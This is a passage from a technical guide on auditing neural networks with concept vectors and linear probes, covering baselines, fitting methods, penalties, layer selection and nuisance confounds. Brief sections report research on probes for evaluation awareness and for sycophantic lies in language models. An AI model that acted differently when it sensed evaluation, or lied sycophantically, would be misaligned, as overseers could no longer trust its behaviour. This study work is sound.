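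Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, on cartoon scenes whose exact contents they knew. A probe for the positions of people and animals explained 88% of the variance in position (R² = 0.88) for the trained model and 33% for an untrained copy. The gap depends heavily on the penalty that the probe, a ridge regression, places on large weights. A fixed penalty lowers the untrained network's score more because that network's activations vary less. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained R² doubled to 0.66. An auditor who tunes the penalty on the trained model and reuses it for the baseline will overstate what training contributed.

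Their paper also proposes measuring reverse predictivity, the share of the activations' variance that the known factors can linearly explain. It was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Twelve factors can't explain more variance than the twelve strongest directions contain, so the paper also divides by that ceiling. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 0.35 of the ceiling and the untrained one 0.05. Training had added structure related to the factors, but they still left most of the variance unexplained. In larger DINOv3 models, the positions could be decoded better (0.855 rising to 0.914) but explained less of the variance (0.257 falling to 0.169).

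An audit of one concept shouldn't require a minimum reverse predictivity. With two equally large classes, reverse predictivity equals 1/(1 + 4t), where t is the noise ratio, so an ordinary t of 20 gives about 0.012. A low value means that the vector needs a large sample, not that the concept is absent or unused, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure undervalues concepts on low-variance directions. It can also mislead in comparisons. On two standard image benchmarks, the trained network decoded the factors better than its untrained copy but had the lower reverse predictivity.

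### What the input already gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises the word-frequency baseline. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

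In two datasets of gene activity in single cells, probes of a biological model had R² values of 0.81 and 0.57, but the shares recovered were similar, at 57% and 52%. How deeply each cell was sequenced, a technical property of the measurements, already gave an R² of 0.60 in the first dataset and only 0.13 in the second.

The ceiling matters when two teams use different data. In a simulation where Garg could calculate both limits exactly, changing the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The probe's R² fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the representation was worse.

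Garg also rechecked four well-known studies of language models. The floors come from classifiers that read only short runs of characters or words. For the board game Othello, the floor comes from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring all later flips.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| A user's age, gender, education or status, from a conversation (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
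| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello discs as black or white, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello discs as own or opponent's, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |

The first row should worry anyone auditing how a model treats protected groups. The conversations were role-played to reveal the attribute, and a classifier that doesn't use the model at all identifies it about as well as the probe does. As Garg notes, such scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attribute. The truth result is much stronger, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help in judging translations.

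The floor depends on which simple description the analyst chooses, and a better text classifier might raise it. The ceiling is often unknown. Garg set it to 1 for the language-model studies, which can only lower the share recovered. An audit report should therefore give the raw floor next to the probe's score, and the auditors should state their choice of floor before anyone sees the results.

### Averaging over positions or channels

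Averaging over the grid of an image layer reduces d. Mikriukov and colleagues studied how this affects stability in three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three image classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet). They compared whole vectors, with one entry for every channel at every position, with vectors averaged over positions (one entry per channel) and vectors averaged over channels (one entry per position). For the detectors, the concepts were "head", "torso" and "legs", shown as image patches on a background of random noise. For the classifiers, they were "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots". In the main experiment, the researchers fitted each vector 15 times on 80 images per concept and tested it on 20 more. In further experiments, they used 20, 40 and 60 training images.

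Their stability metric multiplies two quantities. Separability is the average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concept images detected. Consistency is the run-to-run agreement. The results for the earliest YOLOv5 layer they examined were:

| Vector | Consistency | Separability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over positions | 0.977 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
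| Averaged over channels | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.223 |
| Whole | 0.346 | 0.576 | 0.199 |

Averaging over positions gave the best product overall in all six networks, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend it as the default. The other two vectors in this layer separate their concepts less well than their F1 scores suggest. Each concept was tested against the other two, so if all three are equally common, a classifier that labels every image positive has an F1 of 0.5.

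The agreement of 0.346 may be due as much to the fitting method as to the size of the vector. The runs differed in their starting conditions. The difference of means has no starting conditions, so it would have produced the same vector in every run on identical images. When a layer has far more numbers than there are images, many directions separate the images equally well, and the one the classifier finds can depend on the starting point. Gradient descent without a penalty only adds multiples of the training activations to the weights, so any part of the starting vector perpendicular to all those activations stays in the result. A penalty shrinks that part toward zero, which may be why Wenkmann and Garreau, who used a penalty in their logistic regression, found that the starting point hardly mattered.

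Multiplying consistency by separability also hides which of the two is low, so an auditor should report them separately. In the deepest ResNet-50 layer, the channel-averaged vector had a consistency of 0.976 but a separability of only 0.423. It is repeatable but nearly useless as a detector, and more images are unlikely to help because averaging has removed the information needed to detect the concept. The whole vector had a separability of about 0.97, so it works well as a detector. Its consistency was only 0.648, but more data or a stronger penalty might stabilise it.

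Averaging over channels discards information about which filters responded, and the poor separability suggests that this is most of the information about the concept. Averaging over positions discards information about where the filters responded. This is harmless for "striped" but not for "pedestrian on the left", because an image and a rearranged version of it can have the same average for every channel.

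Averaging over positions can lower or raise the noise ratio t, depending on how the concept and the noise are spread across positions. Suppose a concept shifts a channel equally at all 784 positions of a grid. Averaging divides t by 784 if the noise is independent between positions, but has no effect if the noise is the same at every position. Now suppose the concept is a watermark that always affects the same single position, and the noise is again shared. Averaging then multiplies t by 784, because it dilutes the signal without reducing the noise. Real layers fall between these cases, so a team should measure t with and without averaging in its pilot.

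Mikriukov and colleagues also tested the stability of concept sensitivity by recomputing the gradient of the network's output as an average over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. In ResNet-50 and YOLOv5, the sign of the sensitivity stayed the same in at least 90% of cases at every layer. The size of the sensitivity was less stable. In the earliest ResNet-50 layer, it changed on average by 31% for whole vectors and 21% for position-averaged ones.

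A language model's activation at a single token has no grid to average, so analysts can reduce it with principal component analysis instead, which keeps only the directions along which activations vary most. This would have lost little in the DINOv3 experiment, where the top 17 directions contained 90% of the variance that the factors could explain, compared with 55 to 59 directions in untrained copies. But it may entirely remove a concept that lies along a low-variance direction, so the team should check that held-out accuracy doesn't drop, and should choose the directions from training data only.

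### Why fitting methods find different directions

Changing the fitting method can change the vector even when the data are unlimited. The difference of means, δ, estimates how the average activation shifts when the concept is present. A classifier's weights define the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the discriminant direction. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this direction as the data grow.

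Take two features. The concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.19) × (1, −0.9),

which is proportional to (1, −0.9). Its cosine with δ is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. The second feature gets a large negative weight although the concept doesn't affect it. It is useful because it contains most of the same noise as the first feature, and subtracting it cancels that noise. The AUROC is 0.95 along the discriminant direction and 0.76 along δ.

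If one audit team uses the difference of means and another uses logistic regression, their vectors could therefore have a cosine of 0.74 no matter how many examples they collect. High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In Nabi's experiment, both methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 at their best layers, yet the cosine between their directions averaged 0.85 across layers, with a minimum of about 0.75.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes support vector machines as the most common choice for finding concept vectors. They use the hinge loss, which is zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side affect the final direction, so replacing a few of them can move it noticeably. In a two-dimensional simulation from the same paper, with overlapping classes, the support vector machine's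 direction changed with the random seed, while the difference of means stayed close to the true direction.

### Penalties and the scale of features

The name "logistic regression" doesn't fully specify a method, because the penalty on large weights also affects the direction. A penalty is needed when the training data are separable, because without one, doubling a separating weight vector always improves the fit. There is then no best solution, and the result depends on when the software stops.

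Ridge regression shows the effect of the penalty most clearly, since its direction is (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In the example above:

| Penalty λ | Direction | Cosine with δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | (1.1, −0.9) | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 0.997 | 0.78 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.76 |

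Logistic regression and support vector machines also approach the difference of means as the penalty grows, provided the classes are equally large. A team that picks the penalty with the best held-out accuracy may therefore move away from the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. Two teams that follow this rule can end up with different penalties, especially if their samples differ in size. With few examples, a strong penalty is often better even for detection, because Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries at d = 4,096 and is hard to estimate.

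The scale of the features also affects how closely the two methods agree. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1 and the concept raises each by 1. The difference of means and the discriminant direction are then both (1, 1). Measuring the first feature in units ten times smaller multiplies its values by ten. The difference of means becomes (10, 1), but the discriminant direction becomes (0.1, 1), because a classifier needs a smaller weight for larger numbers. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.2. Pahde and colleagues prove this opposite scaling for logistic regression without a penalty.

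Many analysts first standardise the features by dividing each one by its standard deviation. This stops a penalty from favouring features just because their values are large, but it leaves correlations unchanged and so would not change the 0.74. The resulting vector is in the standardised space, and converting it back is easy to get wrong. Analysts must divide classifier weights by the standard deviations to keep the scores the same, but multiply a difference of means by them because it describes a movement of the activations. Two teams that use the same data and method but different conversions will report different vectors.

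### Pattern-based vectors

Pahde and colleagues argue that most uses of concept vectors need the direction in which the concept moves the activations, and that classifier weights are the wrong estimate of it. They predict each entry of the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does, and collect the slopes into a "pattern-based vector". For a yes-or-no concept, this vector is exactly the difference of means. The method can also handle graded labels.

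Suppose that in the two-feature example the network's output rises with the second feature and does not depend on the first. The concept changes only the first feature, so it has no effect on the output, and the concept sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly zero. Along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.9), the sensitivity is −0.9 for every input, so an auditor who used that direction would wrongly report that the concept consistently lowers the output. Pahde and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulation, where the sensitivity measured with a support vector machine depended on the angle of the irrelevant noise.

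They also tested real image networks with concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. For each image, they defined the true direction as the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In VGG16, an older image classifier, difference-of-means vectors were closer to the true direction than vectors from support vector machines at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, although the support vector machines separated the examples better. This comparison favours the difference of means by design, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations. It is the right test for an auditor who wants to know what adding the concept does, but it doesn't show how to detect the concept.

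Repairing networks provides more independent evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained models to rely on the timestamp, then retrained them with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. When every test image had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 0.28 before the repair. It rose to at most 0.37 when the concept vector came from classifier weights, and to 0.69 when it came from the difference of means. The advantage was much smaller in other networks. In ResNet-50, for example, the best classifier-based repair reached 0.69 and the difference of means 0.71. For a real artefact, sticking plasters in the photographs, all methods performed about equally in every network tested.

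The difference of means also tolerates random labelling errors well. If a fraction p of the supposed concept examples are really ordinary reference examples, the expected difference shrinks from δ to (1 − p)δ, which has the same direction. When Pahde and colleagues deliberately mislabelled examples, the quality of the classifier vectors fell quickly, while that of the difference of means stayed high.

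The discriminant direction remains the better choice for detection, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.76 in the example. Pahde and colleagues also consider it the better choice for applications that only need to detect whether a concept is present.

The discriminant direction can also be closer to the concept than the difference of means is. The argument for pattern-based vectors assumes that irrelevant variation is unrelated to the label, but in collected data it often is related. Suppose the concept moves the first feature by 1, but the concept examples also happen to be longer, which moves the second feature by 0.5 on average. The difference of means is (1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.89 to the true direction (1, 0). If length varies a lot within each class, so that the second feature has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the discriminant direction is (1, 0.05), with a cosine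 of 0.999. The classifier gives the second feature little weight because it varies so much for other reasons. This doesn't happen if length hardly varies within each class.

The better method depends on how the examples were made. If the team creates matched pairs that differ only in the concept, the difference of means estimates the concept's effect directly and has no penalty to tune. If the examples were collected without matching, a large difference between the directions the two methods find is a reason to check which other properties differ between the groups before choosing either vector.

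## Choosing the layer

After collecting examples and choosing a fitting method, a team still has to decide which layer to read. Large networks have dozens of layers, and each gives a different vector for the same concept. Two of these vectors can lead an auditor to opposite conclusions.

### Why every layer has its own vector

In a convolutional network, each layer has its own set of filters, and each entry of its activation is the response of one filter at one position. The tenth channel in one layer is unrelated to the tenth channel in the next. Layers often differ in size too, and a vector with 64 entries has no cosine with one that has 128. (ResNet-50 is a partial exception. Its blocks add their output to their input, so neighbouring blocks of equal size share coordinates to some extent.)

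Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers share a list of d numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list. Vectors from different layers therefore have the same number of entries, so one can compute the cosine between them.

The residual stream still changes from layer to layer. The difference of means after a layer equals the difference before it plus the difference between what the layer adds, on average, with and without the concept. Suppose the difference is (1, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 1) more when the concept is present than when it is absent. The new difference is (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one. If the layer after that adds (−1, 1) to the difference, it becomes (0, 2). This is perpendicular to the original vector, although the class means are now twice as far apart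 as they were at the start.

Layers also add variation unrelated to the concept. A classifier's direction depends on that variation, so it can change from one layer to the next even when the difference of means stays the same.

### What it would mean for two layers to agree

Because a cosine can't compare layers with different coordinates, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare what the vectors do to the network. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, so that it turns the earlier activation a₁ into the later activation a₂. The concept vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

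f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input.

Moving the earlier activation along v₁ and then running the network up to the later layer must produce the same activation there as moving the later activation along v₂. The rest of the network then receives the same input in both cases, so the two vectors have the same effect on the output.

This condition is very strict because v₁ has to cause the same later change for every input. Nicolson and colleagues proved that a smooth f meets it only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly each time the activation moves by v₁. Trained networks aren't linear, and they are unlikely to repeat along a concept direction. Many contain the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If v₁ raises an entry by 1, the ReLU's output rises by 1 when the entry starts at 3, by 0.5 when it starts at −0.5, and not at all when it starts at −3, so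 no single v₂ can match all three changes.

Since exact consistency is out of reach, the size of the mismatch matters more. The mismatch is the length of the difference between the two sides of the equation, with each push scaled to about 1% of the typical activation length. For "striped" vectors near the end of ResNet-50, it was smaller than for random directions or for vectors fitted to random images, so the two layers' vectors have something in common. Searching for the best possible v₂ reduced the mismatch further, but not to zero. The search in effect finds the typical change that v₁ causes in the later layer, and the remaining mismatch reflects how much that change varies between images.

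The "striped" vectors from different layers therefore don't just encode the same information in different forms. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that they represent different components of the concept. The researchers generated images that strongly activate the "car" vectors. The images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed whole sections of cars.

### When layers lead to opposite conclusions

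When two layers give conflicting results on photographs, it is hard to tell which is right, because nobody knows for certain what the network should respond to. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains four objects, and the researchers control their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped squares" or "solid red squares". The simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which gives 69 classes with two or three properties each. A network can identify all these classes only if it uses colour, shape and texture correctly, so the researchers know which concepts should raise which outputs in an accurate network.

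They then computed TCAV scores layer by layer and compared each with the average score of random vectors, which is usually close to 0.5. In a small convolutional network trained on Elements, probes detected shapes with over 93% test accuracy in every layer examined. Yet the score of "cross" for the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth. The negative result is more plausible, since a cross can't also be a square, but an auditor who tested only the fourth layer would have reported a positive influence.

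In ResNet-50, the "striped" probes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Scores from the earlier layers suggested that stripes don't matter for the classes "tiger" and "leopard", whereas a layer near the end of the network gave a clearly positive score for both. A positive score makes sense for tigers, but leopards have spots, so the later layer isn't obviously right about both animals.

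A third conflict arose in a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. A ruler in the picture appeared to raise the malignancy output when Nicolson and colleagues tested one layer and to lower it when they tested a later one. The probes' accuracies differed by less than 1%, so the researchers could not use accuracy to choose between the layers, and they drew no conclusion. The later layer is the last block of a ResNet-50, which they excluded from their ImageNet tests. Its result is also doubtful because only averaging and a weighted sum follow that block, so the output has the same gradient for every image and the TCAV score of a single vector can only be 0 or 1.

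To find out how often layers disagree, the researchers calculated the share of layers whose score lies above the random average. They subtracted 0.5 from this share, doubled the result and ignored its sign. This consistency score is 1 if all layers are on the same side of the average and 0 if they split evenly. Its mean was 0.841 for 690 pairs of a concept and a class in Elements and 0.868 for 96 pairs in ResNet-50. If each of eight layers were an independent coin toss, the mean would be 0.27, so the layers usually agree. But about 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ResNet-50 had scores of roughly 0.5 or less. With eight layers, a score of 0.5 means that six layers are on one side of the average and two are on the other.

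The ResNet-50 figure is based only on the eight blocks from layer 3.0 to layer 4.1. The researchers preferred late layers because these contain less information irrelevant to the output and can represent more complex concepts. Their probes did tend to become more accurate with depth, but colours in Elements were easy to detect in every layer. In the melanoma network, the probes for dark corners and dark borders became less accurate in later layers, probably because those concepts depend on position.

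Nicolson and colleagues recommend building vectors at several layers. This is a good way to find conflicts between layers, but agreement is less conclusive. Many medical concepts in the melanoma network had consistent scores across layers, but the researchers still declined to interpret them because the vectors seemed entangled with other concepts.

### Merging the layers into one vector

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat disagreement between layers as a defect and propose a single "global" concept vector to remove it. Their method has four steps:

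1. For each layer, train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a concept vector to a fixed length and then reconstructs it. The compressed vectors from all layers have the same length.
2. Adjust the compressed vectors so that those for the same concept become similar across layers, while those fitted to random images stay apart from them.
3. Combine the adjusted vectors with an attention mechanism, which learns how to weight information from different layers, and average the results.
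4. Decode the combined vector into a separate vector for each layer, and compute TCAV scores there in the usual way.

The training in the third step minimises both the variance of the TCAV scores across layers and the loss of similarity between each decoded vector and the layer's own vector. In the main experiments, the variance has three times the weight of the similarity loss.

After testing the method on three image classifiers with 50 images per concept, He and colleagues report that it reduces the variation in scores between layers, lowers the scores of concepts they consider irrelevant (such as "dotted" for zebras) and makes the scores harder to manipulate with small changes to the input. In another test with 500 images per concept, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.175 to 0.056 for the concept "human" and the class "groom". For "bird" and "robin", it fell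 only from 0.132 to 0.102.

The lower variation is weak evidence that the merged scores are right, because the method is trained to produce it. Suppose a concept has a TCAV score of 0.9 in half the layers and 0.1 in the other half. A merged vector that scores 0.5 in every layer has no variance, but it gives the same result as a concept that doesn't matter in any layer. The similarity term is meant to prevent this. In an experiment without this term, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 across the layers.

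Merging also replaces the choice of layer with several less visible choices. When the researchers varied the weights of the training terms and the length of the compressed vectors for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogleNet, the mean merged score ranged from 0.51, which indicates no influence, to 0.84, which indicates a strong one. A second team would have to use the same settings to get the same result.

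An auditor may also need to see the differences between layers. A model might compute an applicant's gender in its middle layers and make little use of it later, or the reverse, and a single merged score would hide this. Calling high scores for "dotted" spurious assumes that a zebra detector never responds to dots, which the audit should test. Elements would be a better test of the merging method, because the correct answer is known and one could check whether merging moves the scores towards it. Until someone does that, an auditor who reports a merged score should also report the score for each layer.

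### Tuning layer and readout position in language models

With language models, the layer is usually one of several settings that researchers tune together. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, describe the process in unusual detail. They wanted a probe that separates true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, and they judged each candidate by how well a probe fitted to one type of truth worked on the others. Their five types covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They tuned the settings in stages:

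- They first fixed logistic regression with a penalty of 1 and averaged the activations over all tokens of the statement. With these settings they tested every fifth layer and kept the best five.
- At those five layers, they compared three fitting methods and three ways of using the tokens in training (the last token, the average, or every token as a separate example). This makes at least 45 combinations. They also tested whether to rescale the activations. Logistic regression on the token average came out best.
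- Finally, they tried six penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10,000. They settled on a penalty of 10⁻⁴ at layer 33.

Such a staged search saves a lot of computing time, but it can miss the best combination. The researchers picked the five layers using a penalty 10,000 times stronger than the final one, and another layer might have worked better with the weaker penalty. For their other models, they kept the same fitting method and token average and tuned only the layer. The best layer was among the middle layers of each model, and it was the same before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

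The penalty affected one of the paper's findings. In the Llama models, post-training moved the direction for sycophantic lies (agreeing with a user against the model's own earlier answer) away from the directions for other falsehoods. In two Qwen models, the same shift appeared only with a penalty of 1, not with the 10⁻⁴ chosen earlier by tuning. Ying and colleagues disclose this. The difference is a good reason to report a finding under more than one setting.

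The readout position can matter as much as the layer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 prompt pairs to build vectors contrasting evaluation with ordinary use in six models. Each pair framed the same task in two ways. They took the difference of means at the last token in every layer and tested it on 100 ordinary user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark, repeating the test with ten different samples.

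In five of the models, the AUROC peaked after the first layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in all later ones. A team that had decided in advance to read the last token at a middle layer would have concluded that this model doesn't represent the contrast. Heidari and colleagues therefore also averaged the probe score over all tokens of the prompt. The middle layers then separated the two kinds of prompt, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3.

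An AUROC of 0.3 is below chance. Flipping the vector's sign would raise it to 0.7, but the 16 pairs had already fixed the sign, and changing it after looking at the test data would be another form of tuning. A decision threshold set on two other benchmarks also gave accuracy below chance. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark, and they don't know why the last-token signal disappears. An auditor can't use such a vector as a measure, however well it separates the classes on any one benchmark.

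### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Picking the layer with the highest test score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe's true AUROC is 0.80 at each of them, and each measured value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is about what 100 positive and 100 negative test examples would give. The largest of 32 such errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations above zero, so the best layer will appear to have an AUROC of about 0.86, with the extra 0.06 due entirely to random error.

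Teams usually test all layers on the same examples, so the errors are not independent. An unusually easy test set, for example, raises every layer's score. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is 2.07 × 0.03 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between the errors of two layers | Average excess of the best of 32 layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 |
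| 0.99 | 0.006 |

Error shared by all layers doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it remains in the reported score. The excess also shrinks if one layer really is much better than the rest, because that layer will then be chosen whatever the errors are. Trying more settings increases the excess slowly. If the errors are independent, the best of 200 equally good combinations would score about 0.08 too high, and the best of 1,000 about 0.10 too high.

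Ying and colleagues tuned their probe on the same five types of truth that supply some of their main results, so those results are inflated, though probably only slightly. With 600 true and 600 false statements and an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.007, and the best of 45 equally good, independent settings would score only about 0.014 too high. The tuning didn't use the tests on sycophantic lies, so it didn't inflate their near-chance results (an AUROC of about 0.55). However, those results come from a layer chosen for the five types, and in most of the models, transfer between sycophancy and the other types peaked once in the middle layers and again in the late ones.

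Heidari and colleagues report that the best layer of every model has an AUROC above 0.7. In a single test with 100 prompts of each kind, an uninformative probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the highest AUROC among 64 uninformative layers would be roughly 0.60 on average. Selecting the highest score from chance variation can't explain an AUROC of 0.7, though it could easily explain one of 0.58.

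Selecting a layer by its test accuracy causes another problem, which a small excess in that accuracy can hide. If 32 layers are equally good, two teams with separate test sets will choose the same one only about once in 32 attempts. Correlated errors don't make agreement more likely, because they make the layers' scores more alike without favouring any layer. The two teams could then report nearly identical accuracies for vectors from different layers, which they can't compare directly.

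### Ways to limit the bias

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer before looking at any results, for example at half the model's depth or wherever an earlier study of the same model found the concept. The reported score then has no selection bias, and a second team can use the same layer. But the layer may be a poor one for this concept or model, as a middle layer with a last-token readout would have been for Nemotron3-49B, so a failure there doesn't show that the concept is absent.

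Choosing the layer on separate data avoids inflating the reported score. Suppose a team has 200 positive and 200 negative test examples, and the true AUROC is 0.80 at every layer. If the team uses all 400 examples both to choose among 32 layers and to report the result, the random error is 0.022 and the score is too high by up to 0.046 on average. If it chooses the layer on one half and reports the score from the other, the average excess disappears, but the random error rises to about 0.03. The larger random error is usually worth accepting. As with split-half agreement, the two halves must not share material. Ying and colleagues could have gone further by tuning on three types of truth and reporting transfer to the other two.

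Cross-validation can use the data more efficiently if the team repeats the entire layer selection process within each training portion. But the team may then choose different layers for different portions, and the final score measures the selection process rather than any one vector. The team still needs fresh data to test an audit finding about a particular vector.

A team can also report the whole curve over layers, as Heidari and colleagues do. Readers can then see whether the peak is a broad plateau or a single layer that scores well above its neighbours, and whether the curve falls below chance anywhere. The curve alone doesn't determine the verdict, and a reader who looks only at its highest point brings the bias back. To test that point against chance, the team can shuffle the labels, refit the probe at every layer, record the best score across all layers, and repeat this many times.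 The real best score has to beat these shuffled best scores. Because each shuffle uses the same labels at every layer, the comparison accounts for the correlation between layers.

Averaging the probe scores of several layers removes the need to pick one, provided the team chooses the set of layers beforehand and puts the scores on a common scale. Averaging reduces noise when the layers make different errors, but weak layers dilute the signal from strong ones. Suppose two of eight layers separate the classes by two standard deviations and the other six not at all. Either good layer alone has an AUROC of 0.92, but the average of all eight has an AUROC of only 0.84 if the noise is independent between layers. The average also isn't a direction at any single layer, so an auditor can't push one layer's activations along it or measure the output's sensitivity to it there.

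For a first audit of a model, it is best to select the layer on separate data and publish the results for every layer tested. Later audits of the same model can use the same layer.

### Accuracy, agreement and effect on the output

To use any of these remedies, the team must know what it is selecting for. The layer with the most accurate probe may not have the most repeatable vector. For example, two layers might each have a within-class variance of 1 in every direction in which activations vary. In layer A, activations vary in 400 directions and the class means are 2 apart, so the noise ratio t is 400/4 = 100. In layer B, activations vary in 5 directions and the means are 1 apart, so t is 5/1 = 5.

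| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC along the true direction | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of a vector from 50 examples per class | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement of two such vectors | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The best layer depends on the sample size. With 50 examples per class, the two layers have about the same held-out AUROC, but two teams would find very similar vectors in layer B and very different ones in layer A. With thousands of examples, layer A would be better because its vector would be stable and more accurate than layer B's.

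Choosing the layer with the highest agreement is also risky. The vector there may be stable because it reflects something easy to measure, such as sentence length, instead of the concept. In the vision networks discussed earlier, one deep layer gave highly repeatable vectors that barely detected their concepts.

Selecting for effect on the output can favour yet another layer. A concept may be easiest to read after the model has already used it, at a layer where changing the activation no longer alters the decision. Choosing the layer with the most decisive TCAV score is particularly unwise, as it would select the last block of ResNet-50, where each vector scores exactly 0 or 1 because the gradient is the same for every input. A better measure there is how much the output changes when one pushes the activation along the concept vector by a fixed fraction of its typical length, compared with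 the same push in random directions.

Even within one layer, a direction can detect a concept accurately without steering the model as expected. Ying and colleagues extracted a general truth direction and several directions specific to one type of statement, then pushed a smaller Llama model along each at layer 15. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it. In their larger model, general directions of this kind had detected truth well across all statement types.

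The criterion for choosing a layer should depend on what the audit is meant to show. Held-out accuracy is enough to show that a concept can be read from the activations, but showing that the model uses the concept requires a layer where changing the activation changes the output. If another team should be able to confirm the vector itself, the layer must also have acceptable split-half agreement at the available sample size. A team that needs all three should set a minimum for each beforehand and choose a layer that meets them all, even if another layer has higher accuracy.

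## Checking that the vector measures the named concept

A vector can have high split-half agreement at a well-chosen layer, beat the shuffled-label and untrained-network baselines, and still measure a mixture of the named concept and something else. In Klein's restaurant-review scores, T measures praise of the service, and T + 0.5N mixes in praise of the food. Both have a perfect AUROC, as does any T + αN with α between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish them. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because neither score contains any sampling error. A second team that drew its reviews from the same source could find the same mixture.

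### Measuring nuisance sensitivity

To find out how much of a nuisance attribute a score contains, Klein edits texts so that only the nuisance changes and records how far the score moves:

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in the score when only the nuisance flips) / (average score gap between texts with and without the concept)

The change is positive if the score rises when the nuisance takes the value that usually accompanied the concept in training. The gap is measured on test texts in which concept and nuisance are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits don't shift the score on average, and 1 means editing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the concept would. For T + 0.5N, the edit moves the score by 0.5 and the gap is 1, so the sensitivity is 0.5. Rises and falls can cancel in an average, so Klein also reports the average absolute change, and compares both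 measures with their values for placebo edits that only swap neutral words for synonyms.

If the concept and the nuisance are correlated in the training examples, the difference of means mixes the two. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by u and the nuisance shifts it by v, both of length 1, and the nuisance is present in a share ρ of the concept examples and 1 − ρ of the reference examples. The average activations then contain ρv and (1 − ρ)v respectively, so the difference of means is u + (2ρ − 1)v. At ρ = 0.9 this is u + 0.8v. If u and v are perpendicular, the nuisance sensitivity is 0.8, and the vector's cosine with u is 0.78 however large the sample.

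Balanced examples don't always solve the problem, because the model may represent the two attributes along similar directions, u and v. If the cosine between u and v is c, the sensitivity is (c + 2ρ − 1)/(1 + (2ρ − 1)c), which equals c when ρ = 1/2.

| Share ρ | Sensitivity, u and v perpendicular | Sensitivity, cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (balanced) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

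Trained classifiers have the same problem. In Klein's simulation with perpendicular directions, the sensitivity of every standard fitting method rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at ρ = 0.9. Overlap also occurs in real models. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where a linear probe predicts one attribute from a representation that mainly encodes another.

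### Equally accurate probes with different mixtures

Klein tested four combinations of target and nuisance in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

- praise for the service in restaurant reviews, with opinion of the food as the nuisance
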